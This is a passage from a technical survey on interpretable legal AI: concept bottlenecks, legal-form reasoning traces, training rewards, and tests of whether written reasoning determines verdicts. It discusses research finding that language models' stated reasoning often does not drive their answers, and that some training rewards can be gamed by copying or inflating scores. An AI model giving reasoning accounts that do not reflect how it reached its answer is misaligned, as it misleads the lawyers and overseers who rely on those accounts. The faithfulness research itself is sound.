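$$\text{sim}(z,p)=\log\frac{(z-p)^2+1}{(z-p)^2+\epsilon}$$

The similarity is high when the sentence is close to the prototype and near zero when it is far away. Each concept's score comes from the most similar sentence. An expert decided whether each concept counts for or against each outcome, and training could change the size of a weight but not its sign.

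| Model | Correct outcome | Correct concept ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no concepts | 68.7% | – |
| Labelled concepts, sentences read separately | 60.8% | 45.9% |
| Labelled concepts, sentences read in context | 66.3% | 19.8% |
| Unlabelled prototypes, sentences read in context | 69.0% | 12.3% |

With the best concept recognition, accuracy fell by 7.9 percentage points on the insurance cases and 6.8 on a second dataset of beer reviews. Kenny and Shah report the average, 7.34 points, as the accuracy lost to regulation. The table suggests that the loss depends on how accurately the model must recognise the concepts. Reading sentences in context recovers most of the lost accuracy, but concept recognition then drops towards 12.5%, the rate expected from random guessing among eight concepts. On the beer reviews, one model with labelled concepts did slightly better than the original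 (85.1% against 84.2%), although the paper's text attributes that result to models without labels.

The concepts are also less informative than they could be. One of them, "insured vehicle liable", is almost the verdict itself. Kenny and Shah preferred such broad concepts to narrow ones like "ran a red light" because broad ones generalise better. A driver who wants to know why the insurer blames her would learn more from being told that she ran a red light, but she would have to find that in the highlighted sentence.

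### Whether the concepts help people

Kenny and Shah also tested their model with eight professional claims adjusters, who each classified eight statements. They averaged 110 seconds per statement with the model and 123 without it, and made one mistake in total. The paper reports a statistically significant difference between adjusters who became faster and those who became slower, but Kenny and Shah grouped the adjusters by that same outcome, so the groups were bound to differ. The pilot shows little more than that adjusters can work with such a system.

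*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two much larger experiments, though not on legal tasks. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people classified sparrows as one of two species. The bottleneck had six concepts and was correct on 80% of the items shown.

| Help given | Emails, people correct | Birds, people correct |
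|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

People who saw the concepts did better than those who had no help, but they did not do significantly better overall than those who saw only the model's answer in either experiment. The concepts helped most clearly with emails that the model got wrong. People who saw only its answer judged 55% of these correctly, compared with 68% for those who also saw the concepts. A court would want this kind of help, since the main danger is a wrong prediction that nobody questions.

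About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did. Among those who did, accuracy on birds was 86%, significantly above the 79% for the answer alone. They may simply have been more motivated, although the same comparison showed no gain for emails.

### Concepts that resist a list

The central objection to a legal bottleneck is that many legal concepts are open-textured, meaning that no definition settles all their future applications. H. L. A. Hart's standard example is a rule banning vehicles from a park, which plainly covers cars but may or may not cover toy cars. Suppose the landlord in the deposit dispute may deduct a reasonable sum for cleaning. A display of "deduction reasonable: 0.6" would identify the disputed question but give no reason for either answer.

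Bogani and colleagues' results bear on this indirectly. The email concepts, such as "time pressure", were open to interpretation, and editing them didn't improve accuracy. The birds' markings were easier to verify, and editing them was associated with better answers. Bogani and colleagues recommend concepts that are as objective as possible, but people were also more familiar with emails than with sparrows, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the vagueness of the email concepts.

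One reply is to break "reasonable" down into factors, such as the size of the deduction compared with the cleaner's invoice, the state of the flat at the start and the length of the tenancy. A reader can then see which factors raised or lowered the score. CATO handles questions that no single rule decides in this way, and the approach works until a case depends on a factor that isn't on the list. If the tenant offered to clean the flat and the landlord refused to let her in, a strict bottleneck without a factor for this cannot take it into account.

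The list of concepts could also be built up gradually. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no concept labels. It starts with a large pool of unnamed patterns extracted from a model's hidden states and an ordinary classifier without a bottleneck. Each round finds the cases where the bottleneck differs most from that classifier and adds the pattern that best accounts for the difference. The process stops after about a few dozen patterns, which are named only at that point. The method worked on two text datasets and on images.

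This addresses the cost of labelling better than it addresses open texture. The method finds what the original classifier relies on, which may be a spurious cue, so Stammer and colleagues advise that people check every proposed name. Because the method learns from past cases, a consideration that no court has yet discussed won't be in the pool. Whether that consideration should count is a legal judgment that past data can't settle.

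A side channel would let the new consideration affect the verdict but would keep it hidden. It seems best to leave the open-textured concept to a person. The model scores the dates and the rent, a judge decides whether the deduction is reasonable, and the predictor shows what follows from each answer. Since a third of Bogani and colleagues' participants never changed the concepts they could edit, the system should leave the reasonableness score blank and give no verdict until the judge fills it in.

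## Reasoning steps written in legal form beside the answer

A model that writes out its reasoning can mention any detail of a case, whereas a concept bottleneck is limited to a fixed list of concepts. For example, the reasoning trace can record that a tenant offered to clean the flat and the landlord refused to let her in. But an ordinary language model doesn't have to base its answer on the trace. Whether the trace can influence the answer depends on which the model writes first and on whether a separate component computes the answer.

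### Forms of legal trace

In a legal syllogism, the major premise states the law, the minor premise states the facts, and the conclusion applies the law to the facts. For the deposit dispute, the minor premise would be that the tenancy ended 45 days ago and the tenant owes no rent. The form is easy to read, but it puts every condition of the rule into one sentence. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) notes that legal theorists dispute whether judges reason in strict syllogisms. Its format groups several rules and facts under each legal issue without pairing them one to one.

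Lawyers also use a form called IRAC (Issue, Rule, Application, Conclusion). It is now common in tests of legal models, and *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) mentions examples on patent decisions and tax penalties. *LEGO* (2026) argues that IRAC guides the procedure but doesn't model how several legal norms interact. If a second statute let the landlord keep the deposit during an insurance claim, IRAC would not show how the two rules interact.

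The right headings don't guarantee the right content either. In *System L*, Li, Feng and Ng (2026) describe a festival organiser who rents a venue for a large event, but a lockdown bans mass gatherings shortly before the date. In their sample IRAC analysis, the organiser is released from the contract, but the Application step wrongly describes the venue as destroyed by a natural disaster. This resembles the precedent they cite, in which a concert hall was destroyed. They themselves note that a lawyer would have to distinguish physical destruction from a temporary ban.

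A more detailed form lists the elements of the rule and gives a finding on each. Adding a formula that connects the elements turns the list into a symbolic sketch, which mixes logic with ordinary words:

$$\text{Due} \leftarrow \text{Ended} \land \text{Over30Days} \land \lnot\,\text{OwesRent}$$

The arrow means "if", $\land$ means "and", and $\lnot$ means "not".

| Element | Finding | Supporting fact |
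|---|---|---|
| Ended | True | The tenancy ended on 1 March |
| Over30Days | True | It is now 15 April, 45 days later |
| OwesRent | False | The tenant has paid all the rent |

With these findings, the right-hand side is true, so the landlord must return the deposit. A reader can check the formula against the rule, each finding against its fact, and the conclusion against the findings. If the trace showed "OwesRent: true" next to "The tenant has paid all the rent", the mistake would be obvious. The sketch doesn't have to be executable, so "owes rent" doesn't need a formal definition.

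### Where the trace sits in the computation

Let $x$ be the question with its facts and law, $z$ the trace and $y$ the answer. When the model writes the trace first, it generates the two with probability

$$p(z,y\mid x)=p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

Changing "OwesRent" to true before the model writes its answer might flip the verdict, but the model still has $x$ as input and can produce an answer without using the trace. It may also have reached a verdict for the tenant before writing the first word of the trace, in which case the trace serves only to justify that verdict.

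When the answer comes first, the order of the factors changes:

$$p(y,z\mid x)=p(y\mid x)\,p(z\mid x,y)$$

The factor for the answer no longer contains the trace $z$, so the answer can influence the trace but not the reverse. Such a trace might still describe the grounds correctly, but editing it would not change the verdict.

In a third arrangement, as in a concept bottleneck, one component writes the trace, $z=g(x)$, and another computes the answer from the trace alone, $y=f(z)$. If $f$ receives only the three truth values in the table, the tenant's name can affect the verdict only by causing a wrong finding. If $f$ is a second language model that reads free text, the wording of the trace can carry extra information, and a trace that ends "so the landlord must pay" already states the answer.

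*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a strict version in which a formal program derives the conclusion along with a proof, and a language model then puts the proof into prose. Each step of the proof contains an explanation, a legal source and a verified value. The proof fully determines the answer, but the prose could misstate the proof.

Using a separate component to write the trace doesn't achieve the same thing. *Elevating Legal LLM Responses* (2025) describes a network that predicts the chain of facts and rules a lawyer's reply would contain. This chain is then added to the user's question. If the language model receives both, its answer still may not depend on the chain.

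### Asking for legal steps in the prompt

The simplest way to get a reasoning trace in legal form is to prompt the model for one. In *Legal Syllogism Prompting*, Jiang and Yang (2023) explained the three parts of a syllogism in two lines, gave the facts of a Chinese criminal case, and told GPT-3 to reason in that form. On 800 cases, 100 for each of eight common charges, the model named the right charge 68.5% of the time, compared with 64.5% when asked for the charge alone and 58.8% when told to "think step by step".

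One of their examples shows how the form might help. A man kicks another to the ground and takes his phone by force. Reasoning step by step, the model treated the kick and the taking as two acts and answered "theft and assault". With the syllogism, it first stated the law on robbery and then described both acts as parts of one offence.

However, Jiang and Yang chose the charges partly because GPT-3 already did well on them. Its accuracy without the syllogism was only about 30% on a much larger test set, mostly because it lacked knowledge of the charges' official names. They also found a robbery case in which the model reached the right verdict but cited Article 266 of the Criminal Law instead of Article 263. A lawyer who looked up Article 266 would find that it didn't support the verdict.

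The advantage did not carry over to American rules. *Chain of Logic* (Servantez, Barrow and colleagues, 2024) compared several prompts on eight tasks involving three rules. Two rules concern whether a court can hear a case, and the third concerns a type of clause in loan agreements. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three rules.

| Model | Question only | Syllogism prompt | Chain of thought | Chain of Logic |
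|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76.3 | 75.5 | 70.1 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4 | 90.4 | 90.1 | 89.1 | 92.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 74.2 | 58.4 | 71.8 | 74.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.8 | 52.2 | 46.4 | 63.1 |

Every model performed worse with either the syllogism prompt or chain of thought than with the bare question. Chain of thought in this study meant showing the model one worked example with reasoning in ordinary prose.

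Chain of Logic also uses one worked example, always from a different rule, and has six steps. In one test question, Dustin lives in Arizona and repairs computers in several states, including Oregon. He has a car crash in Oregon while travelling to a job, and the other driver sues him there.

1. The prompt labels the rule, the facts and the issue.
2. The model splits the rule into elements: A, the defendant lives in the state; B, he has sufficient contacts with it; C, the claim arises from those contacts.
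3. It writes the logical expression, A or (B and C).
4. It turns each element into a question and answers it with a reason: false, true, true.
5. It puts the answers into the expression, giving false or (true and true).
6. It resolves the expression to true, so the Oregon court can hear the case.

With chain of thought, the same model answered that the crash was unrelated to Dustin's repair business. The two traces differ on element C, and Chain of Logic makes this difference easy to find.

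Most of the improvement came from GPT-3.5, especially on questions that require adding sums of money. On one such task, its accuracy was 36 points higher with Chain of Logic than with the question alone. The two open models gained less than half a point over their best alternative. On the loan clauses, GPT-4 did worse with Chain of Logic (92.6%) than with the question alone (100%). Today's models are much stronger, so they may gain little accuracy from the method, but its traces would still be easier to check.

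Servantez and colleagues also removed one step at a time. Accuracy fell by 49.3 points without the separate questions, but by only 5.5 without step 5 and 3.7 without step 6. The model apparently didn't need to write out the logic to combine its findings. The exact figures are doubtful because the task supposedly had 50 test cases, so every drop should be a multiple of two points.

The model generates all six steps in one continuous run, with access to the facts throughout, so it could write "false or (true and true)" and still answer "false". A few lines of code could evaluate the expression instead, which would guarantee that the answer follows from the findings. Solver-based systems take this approach much further.

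### Partly symbolic traces

Outside law, researchers have tested whether adding some symbols to a model's reasoning helps even if no program executes them. *Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Quasi-Symbolic Abstractions* (Ranaldi, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) introduced QuaSAR, a four-step prompt. The model picks out the relevant predicates, variables and constants, restates the problem in a mixture of symbols and words, reasons in that notation, and gives the answer. The deposit sketch above is roughly what the second step would produce.

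Ranaldi and colleagues tested GPT-4o on seven sets of problems in mathematics, science and reading comprehension. QuaSAR beat ordinary chain of thought on all seven, for example by 55.4% to 50.2% on graduate-level science questions. They report an average improvement of 8%, but the scores in their results table work out to an average improvement of 3.8 percentage points.

Their robustness test is more relevant to interpretability. When they shuffled the options in multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.8% with chain of thought but stayed at 90.3% with QuaSAR. The order of the options, like the tenant's name, should not affect the answer. This suggests that the notation made the model less sensitive to irrelevant changes, but not that the answer depended on the symbols.

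Smaller models often did worse when they were only prompted to use the notation. On algebra problems, Qwen2-7B scored 72.6% with QuaSAR and 79.1% with chain of thought. Training on QuaSAR traces from GPT-4o helped some of these models. Llama-3-8B scored 78.4% on the same problems after this training, compared with 72.2% after training on ordinary traces.

*Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (2025) also reports mixed results. With symbols in the trace, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 44.8% to 68.7% on one set of logic problems but fell from 56.9% to 55.9% on another. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) instead uses pairs of proofs, one in words and one in symbols, to find directions in the hidden states that both proofs share. It then steers the model along those directions while the model writes an ordinary trace. This might improve the reasoning,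 but the reader sees no extra symbols to check.

### Training on legal syllogisms

Training can make a model use a legal format consistently, which a prompt alone does not guarantee. *An Explicit Syllogistic Legal Reasoning Framework for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes SyLeR, a system that trains models to answer legal questions as syllogisms. SyLeR first retrieves one statute and three earlier cases linked to it. For each training question, GPT-4o wrote ten syllogisms from these documents and the known correct answer, and the model learned to imitate them.

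The training examples are therefore justifications of an answer that GPT-4o was given before it wrote the first premise. The trained model, by contrast, writes its premises before its answer.

SyLeR then goes through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and training makes those with high rewards more likely. A response that isn't a syllogism gets zero. Otherwise the reward is

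$$r=\tfrac12\,\text{sim}(m,l)+\tfrac16\sum_{i=1}^{3}\text{sim}(m,c_i)+\text{sim}(n,x)+\text{rouge}(\hat y,y)$$

Here $m$ and $n$ are the major and minor premises, $l$ is the statute, the $c_i$ are the three cases and $x$ is the question. The function sim measures how close two texts are in meaning, and the last term measures how many words and phrases the model's conclusion $\hat y$ shares with the correct answer $y$.

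No term checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises. "The tenant has paid all the rent" and "The tenant has not paid all the rent" would probably both get high similarity scores against the facts of the deposit case, since they differ by only one word. The model could also get the maximum score for the minor premise by copying the whole question, although a good minor premise includes only the facts that matter.

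On questions from the Chinese bar examination, SyLeR scored 29.6 for overlap with the reference answers, compared with 27.1 for the best alternative. Overlap is weak evidence of good legal reasoning. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) avoid overlap measures for long answers in *LEXAM*, a benchmark built from 340 law exams, because an answer can closely resemble the correct one and still be badly reasoned. Instead, they have three language models grade each long answer against a professor's solution, and they keep the lowest grade.

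Zhang and colleagues also asked three law graduates to rate answers to 50 questions. SyLeR averaged 4.66 out of 5 for explainability and 4.72 for trustworthiness, compared with 4.12 and 4.23 for a model trained on less structured reasoning. These ratings measure plausibility. The developers hid the models' names, but the headings "Major premise" and "Minor premise" would have made SyLeR's answers easy to recognise.

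Later systems reward more than similarity to source texts. *JPO* (2026) trains a model to write a four-stage trace before predicting the outcome of a criminal case, with separate rewards for the right outcome, a complete structure and consistency between the stages. Rewarding consistency addresses the gap in SyLeR's formula, but a trace can be consistent without having influenced the prediction. *LegalOne* moves from rewards that a program can verify to general assessments against a list of criteria, and aims for shorter reasoning. Shorter traces are easier to read, but a model could also shorten a trace by leaving out a step it used.

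*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) adjusts how much the trace and the final answer each count during training. It also drops any auxiliary reward that stops improving the model's score on a development set. If that score measures only correct answers, the method could drop a reward for sound reasoning once it stops making the answers more accurate.

### Legal-Δ and the informative trace

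The methods above reward what a trace looks like or whether the answer is right. *LegalΔ* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tries to reward the trace's contribution to the answer. It first trains Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on 450 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The model then writes six responses to each of 6,981 questions, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

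The reward has one part for using the right format and another for the answer:

$$R=R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{legal}}\cdot\sigma(T\,\Delta Q),\qquad \Delta Q=\ell(y\mid x,z)-\ell(y\mid x)$$

$R_{\text{legal}}$ is the score for a correct answer. The function $\ell$ is the average logit of the answer's tokens, so $\Delta Q$ is how much the trace raises that average compared with answering directly. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts $\Delta Q$ into a factor between 0 and 1, and $T$, set to 0.2, controls how sensitive the factor is to $\Delta Q$.

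Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, and that "Yes" in the deposit case has a logit of 2 without a trace.

- If a trace raises the logit to 7, then $\Delta Q=5$ and the factor is $\sigma(1)$, or about 0.73.
- If a trace leaves the logit at 2, the factor is $\sigma(0)=0.5$.
- If a trace lowers the logit to −3, the factor is $\sigma(-1)$, or about 0.27.

This part adds no reward for a wrong answer that scores 0, however much the trace supports it. Among correct answers, training favors traces that raise the answer's score.

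Dai and colleagues split $\Delta Q$ into two terms:

$$\Delta Q=\log\frac{p(y\mid x,z)}{p(y\mid x)}+\log\frac{Z_{x,z}}{Z_x}$$

The first term is the pointwise mutual information between trace and answer, which is positive when the trace makes the answer more probable. In the second, $Z$ is the sum of the exponentiated logits of all candidates. Dai and colleagues interpret an increase in $Z$ as greater decisiveness, but this isn't always right. In the first deposit calculation, "Yes" had a logit of 2.0, "No" had 0.5, and the probability of "Yes" was 0.82. If a trace adds 5 to both logits, the probability stays at 0.82, yet $\Delta Q$ is 5 and the factor rises from 0.5 to 0.73. The model can therefore receive a higher reward for a trace that doesn't make the answer more likely.

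Using only the first term would fix this, but an informative trace can still be unfaithful. The trace "The landlord must return the deposit" would raise the answer's score a great deal without giving any reasons. A trace that relies on an invented statute might also raise the score a great deal, as long as the answer is correct. The reward compares the whole trace with no trace, so it can't show which step mattered. A model trained to reason first may also score its answers lower without a trace simply because it wasn't trained to answer that way.

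The reward, unlike SyLeR's, favours traces that affect the model's scores. Reversing one decisive finding in a copy of the trace, and rewarding the model when its answer changes as the law requires, would come closer to measuring faithfulness.

Legal-Δ works fairly well for improving accuracy. The 14-billion-parameter model averaged 72.2 on the main set of Chinese legal tasks, up from 64.2 before training. In a separate comparison on five tasks, removing the information-gain factor lowered the average from 73.5 to 70.5. Sentencing prediction accounted for about three-quarters of that drop, with accuracy falling from 67.1% to 56.2%.

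Dai and colleagues also found that a different model assigned the correct answer a higher probability when given traces from the full version of Legal-Δ. They take this as a sign of better reasoning, but a trace that only states the answer would have the same effect. They report no experiment in which they edit a trace and check whether the verdict changes.

### Drawing the argument

A long trace can be hard to follow, and a diagram may make its structure clearer. *LegalViz* (Onami, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset of 7,010 legal texts paired with diagrams. These are just over 300 different texts from European Union judgments, each in up to 23 languages. Models write each diagram in DOT, a simple language that the free program Graphviz turns into a picture.

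Double octagons represent people or organisations that can hold legal rights, trapeziums legal sources, and squares important statements. Lines between these shapes show relationships and transactions, such as a contract or a notice. In the deposit dispute, a line labelled "keeps deposit" could connect the landlord and the tenant, with the 30-day rule in a trapezium and "The tenant has paid all the rent" in a square.

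The models identify the parties much better than the legal connections. A fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama scored 77.7 for legal entities, 46.3 for legal sources and 24.9 for relationships and transactions. GPT-4, given a few examples, scored 75.3, 21.5 and 23.2. Newer models may do better, but a diagram that shows the right parties but connects them wrongly could seriously mislead someone without legal training.

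LegalViz diagrams the content of a court's text, not how a model reached a decision. A similar program could diagram a model's trace, with an arrow from each fact to its element and from each element to the conclusion. A reader would then easily see that, say, no fact supports "OwesRent: false", which is easy to miss in three pages of prose. The diagram would be no more faithful than the trace, and a model that converts the trace into a diagram might add errors.

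### What users of commercial models see

Many users of commercial reasoning models can't read the full trace. In their 2025 documentation, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic described interfaces that returned summaries of their main models' reasoning instead of the raw text. These policies change between releases, so a law firm would need to check the terms for the model it uses. With open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, users can read the whole trace, edit a step and have the model continue from there.

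This kind of editing is impossible with a summary, because the model's answer doesn't depend on the summary. The summary may also leave out the step that decided the case. Asking for the reply in IRAC form doesn't solve the problem. A reasoning model may settle the deposit dispute in its hidden trace before it writes out the issue, the rule and the application, even though these steps come before the conclusion in the reply.

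## Whether the written steps determine the verdict

A tester can check whether an open-weight model's verdict depends on its trace by editing one step. In the symbolic sketch for the deposit dispute, the tester changes "OwesRent: false" to "OwesRent: true", leaves the facts in the prompt unchanged, and lets the model finish. If the verdict depends on the trace, it should switch from the tenant to the landlord. If it stays with the tenant, the model may have taken its answer directly from the facts.

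*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) separates tests that corrupt the explanation in this way from tests that modify the input. Moving today's date back to 20 March modifies the input, and a model can pass that test by writing a new trace and a new verdict that both fit the new date, even if the verdict doesn't depend on the trace. Editing the trace while keeping the facts fixed tests more directly whether the verdict depends on the written steps.

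### What an edit can prove

An unchanged verdict doesn't always mean that the trace is unfaithful.

- The edit may make no legal difference. Changing "45 days" to "50 days" should leave the verdict as it is.
- The verdict may be correct under both versions. If only 19 days have passed, the landlord wins whether or not the tenant owes rent.
- The model may have noticed a contradiction. The prompt still contains "The tenant has paid all the rent", and a careful clerk who found "owes rent" in the file next to the receipts would trust the receipts.
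- The model may have accepted the edited finding but applied the formula wrongly.

Ignoring the edit may even be sensible in the case of the contradiction, but it still shows that the verdict doesn't depend only on the trace. This matters to a lawyer who expects to correct the model by correcting its findings.

A changed verdict isn't conclusive either. Some models change their answers after almost any change in wording, so the tester needs a control with the same meaning, such as rewriting "OwesRent: false" as "RentOwed: no". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write itself, a problem that Madsen and colleagues' validity condition addresses. Even a test that avoids both problems covers only one finding. The verdict could follow "OwesRent" perfectly and also depend on the tenant's name,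 which the trace never mentions.

### Edits to rubrics, queries and program traces

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of test on twelve open-weight models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. None of its four benchmarks is legal, but in each, as in the deposit sketch, the model writes an intermediate structure and a fixed rule determines which answer follows from it.

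- In RiceChem, the model marks the items of a weighted rubric as true or false for a student's chemistry answer and then gives a score.
- In AVeriTeC, it answers yes-or-no questions about a claim and then judges the claim.
- In TabFact, it writes a query that checks a statement against a table.
- In CRUXEval, it follows the variables through a short Python function and predicts the output.

Let $\hat m_i$ be the structure that the model writes for case $i$, $\hat y_i$ its answer, and $C$ the rule that turns a structure into an answer. After the edit, the structure is $m_i^{*}$ and the new answer is $\hat y_i^{*}$. Somov and colleagues compute two scores:

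$$F_{\text{ID}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[C(\hat m_i)=\hat y_i\big]$$

$$F_{\text{Strong}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[C(\hat m_i)=\hat y_i\ \text{and}\ C(m_i^{*})=\hat y_i^{*}\big]$$

$F_{\text{ID}}$ is the share of cases in which the answer agrees with the model's own structure. $F_{\text{Strong}}$ is the share in which the answer after the edit also agrees with the edited structure. In the deposit dispute, $C$ returns "pay" for the original findings and "don't pay" after the edit. If a model answers "pay" both times, the case counts towards $F_{\text{ID}}$ but not towards $F_{\text{Strong}}$.

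These are the averages for the twelve models:

| Benchmark | $F_{\text{ID}}$ | $F_{\text{Strong}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.23 |

On CRUXEval, agreement falls by half after the edit. Greater size helped on some tasks but not others. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, fell only from 0.83 to 0.70 on RiceChem, but from 0.74 to 0.16 on CRUXEval. Somov and colleagues suggest that strong models compute the output directly from the code and ignore the trace, whereas the chemistry score requires adding up the rubric. The deposit dispute is closer to CRUXEval, because the prompt contains everything needed for a direct answer.

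Models followed edits that put a mistake into a correct structure more often than edits that corrected a wrong one. A lawyer would need the opposite, since the purpose of editing a trace is to correct it. However, the comparison isn't quite fair, because a correction is possible only where the model had already made a mistake, and those cases are probably harder.

Somov and colleagues then gave eight of the models a tool that applied the rule $C$. The model only had to copy its structure into a call to the tool, which returned the answer. In most combinations of model and benchmark, the gap between the two scores fell below 0.03. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty in applying the rule, although on CRUXEval they take the same improvement as evidence that strong models had been bypassing the trace. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because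 the tool makes the rule easier to apply and also stops the model from bypassing the trace. Under either explanation, it is better to have a separate program compute the verdict from the findings.

Instructions did not reliably make the model follow the structure. When the prompt described the structure as the most authoritative evidence, Qwen-3 8B's $F_{\text{Strong}}$ rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on RiceChem but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 on AVeriTeC. Training the model to prefer answers that follow an edited structure raised the RiceChem score more, to 0.73. On AVeriTeC, the same training raised accuracy from 63% to 92% and consistency ($F_{\text{ID}}$) from 0.72 to 0.93, but $F_{\text{Strong}}$ fell slightly, to 0.29. Checking only accuracy and consistency would therefore have missed that the model followed edits no more often than before.

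These results come from moderately sized models, and Somov and colleagues switched off Qwen 3's built-in reasoning mode. The results don't show how a current reasoning model would respond to an edit in the middle of a long legal reasoning trace.

### Swapping the legal authority

In October 2026, Sadhu, Arora and Seth published *Cited but Not Consulted*, a related test on legal material. They kept the facts of each case fixed, changed the legal authority, and checked whether the verdict changed. They tested seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Six are general-purpose, and the seventh is a reproduction of Legal-Δ, whose training rewards informative traces. They prompted each model to reason step by step, name the authority it relied on, and finish with a verdict in a fixed format. Each condition had 30 cases.

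The meaning of "authority" depends on the benchmark. On ECHR, the model decides whether the facts of a European Court of Human Rights case violate Article 8 (private and family life), and then whether they violate Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment). Articles 6 and 14 form a second pair. On SCOTUS, the model decides whether a US Supreme Court opinion belongs to one issue area or another, such as criminal procedure or economic activity. On ContractNLI, it decides whether a non-disclosure agreement contains a particular obligation. On CaseHOLD, it chooses which of five legal holdings fits a gap in a US decision, and the swap replaces the name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe".

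Models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of generations. Their verdicts changed much less consistently, as the ranges across models show:

| Benchmark | Verdict changed, main samples | Verdict changed, cases whose correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| ECHR | 31.0–65.5% | 21.4–53.3% |
| SCOTUS | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
| ContractNLI | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |
| CaseHOLD | 0.0–21.7% | – |

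The high rate at which models named an authority is not very informative because the prompt required them to name one, as Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge. On three of the benchmarks, the question also supplied the authority, and models usually just repeated it in their first sentence.

The rates in the main samples are also hard to judge, because a perfect model wouldn't change its verdict every time. Half of the ECHR cases in each sample involve a violation of the first article. If no case in a sample involved a violation of the second article, a perfect model would change its verdict in 50% of cases. A rate of 45% could then come from a nearly perfect model or from one that changes its verdict in the wrong cases.

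This is why the last column matters more. It covers only cases where one authority requires a yes and the other a no, so the verdict should always change. On ContractNLI, 12 of the 30 agreements were of this kind, and Qwen3-8B changed its answer on 8 of them (66.7%). It changed 13 answers in the full sample, so the other 5 changes were among the 18 answers that should have stayed the same. Its overall rate of 43.3% is close to the ideal of 40%, even though it failed to change 4 answers and wrongly changed 5.

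Even here, some failures may be ordinary errors. To change its verdict correctly, a model has to get two questions right. If it gets each one right 83% of the time, with independent errors, the verdict will change in about 72% of cases. On the ECHR cases whose answers differ, no model got above 53.3%, so errors of this size would explain only part of the shortfall.

In further controls on the European cases, Sadhu and colleagues reworded the question without changing the article or the facts, and five models changed their verdicts in 13.8% to 23.3% of cases. Swapping the article changed 31.0% to 58.6% of verdicts, so the models responded to the law and not only to the wording. When they replaced the article with an invented authority, verdicts changed in 10.0% to 51.7% of cases, and both Qwen models changed more often than they had with the real article. Sadhu and colleagues treat this as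 a baseline for instability, but the result is less clear than the others. Nobody can violate an authority that doesn't exist, so switching to "no violation" may be the right response.

The low rates on CaseHOLD are probably the weakest evidence of unfaithfulness. Sadhu and colleagues say the name of the case may be redundant, and a lawyer who has read the surrounding text could often choose the right holding without it. The highest rate in the study, 76.7% for Llama-3.3-70B on SCOTUS, is not strong evidence of faithful legal reasoning, since the task is to identify what an opinion is about. The same model changed only 40.0% of its verdicts on the European cases.

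With 30 cases per condition, the estimates are imprecise. Llama-3.1-8B changed 58.6% of its verdicts on the first pair of articles, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.4% to 75.9%. Only one of 30 comparisons between pairs of models remains significant after correction for multiple testing, so the results can't support a ranking of the models. Sadhu and colleagues also used a single random seed and limited each response to 1,536 tokens.

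A more basic limitation is that swapping the authority also changes the question, since asking whether prison staff violated someone's privacy is different from asking whether they tortured him. The test shows how far a verdict responds to the law in the prompt, which is important, but it does not alter the written trace. A stricter test would keep asking about Article 8, change a finding or a citation in the trace, and check whether the verdict changes accordingly.

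Legal-Δ's training doesn't seem to have solved the problem. On the first pair of articles, the reproduction changed its verdict in 10 of 30 cases (33.3%), compared with 8 of 30 (26.7%) for the base model. The reproduction combines the published training changes with the closest available base model, so the original might behave differently.

### When the model settles on a verdict

Sadhu and colleagues also tried to find the point in a trace at which a model settles on its verdict. At the end of every sentence, they took the hidden state and converted it into scores for the possible answers, as if the model had to answer immediately. The method, called a logit lens, applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate hidden state:

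$$P_t=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_t)\big)$$

Here LN rescales the hidden state $h_t$, and $W_U$ contains the output weights. For yes-or-no questions, the scores are the probabilities of "YES" and "NO". In the European cases, "violation" and "no violation" each take several tokens, so Sadhu and colleagues used a cruder method. They used a list of keywords to sort the 200 most probable next tokens into the two categories and corrected for how often each category appeared.

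Let $a$ be the answer with the highest score at sentence $i$ and $b$ the runner-up. The decoded label is

$$d_i=\begin{cases}a & \text{if } s_i(a)>0 \text{ and } \big(s_i(b)=0 \text{ or } s_i(a)/s_i(b)\ge 1.5\big)\\ \text{none} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The commitment step $t^{*}$ is the earliest sentence from which the label stays the same until the end. If the last sentence has no label, the commitment step is undefined. With invented scores, the deposit trace might look like this:

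| Sentence | Yes | No | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The landlord has 30 days to return the deposit. | 0.25 | 0.20 | none |
| 2. Unpaid rent would release the landlord. | 0.10 | 0.30 | No |
| 3. The tenancy ended 45 days ago. | 0.40 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 4. The tenant has paid all the rent. | 0.60 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 5. No exception applies. | 0.80 | 0.05 | Yes |

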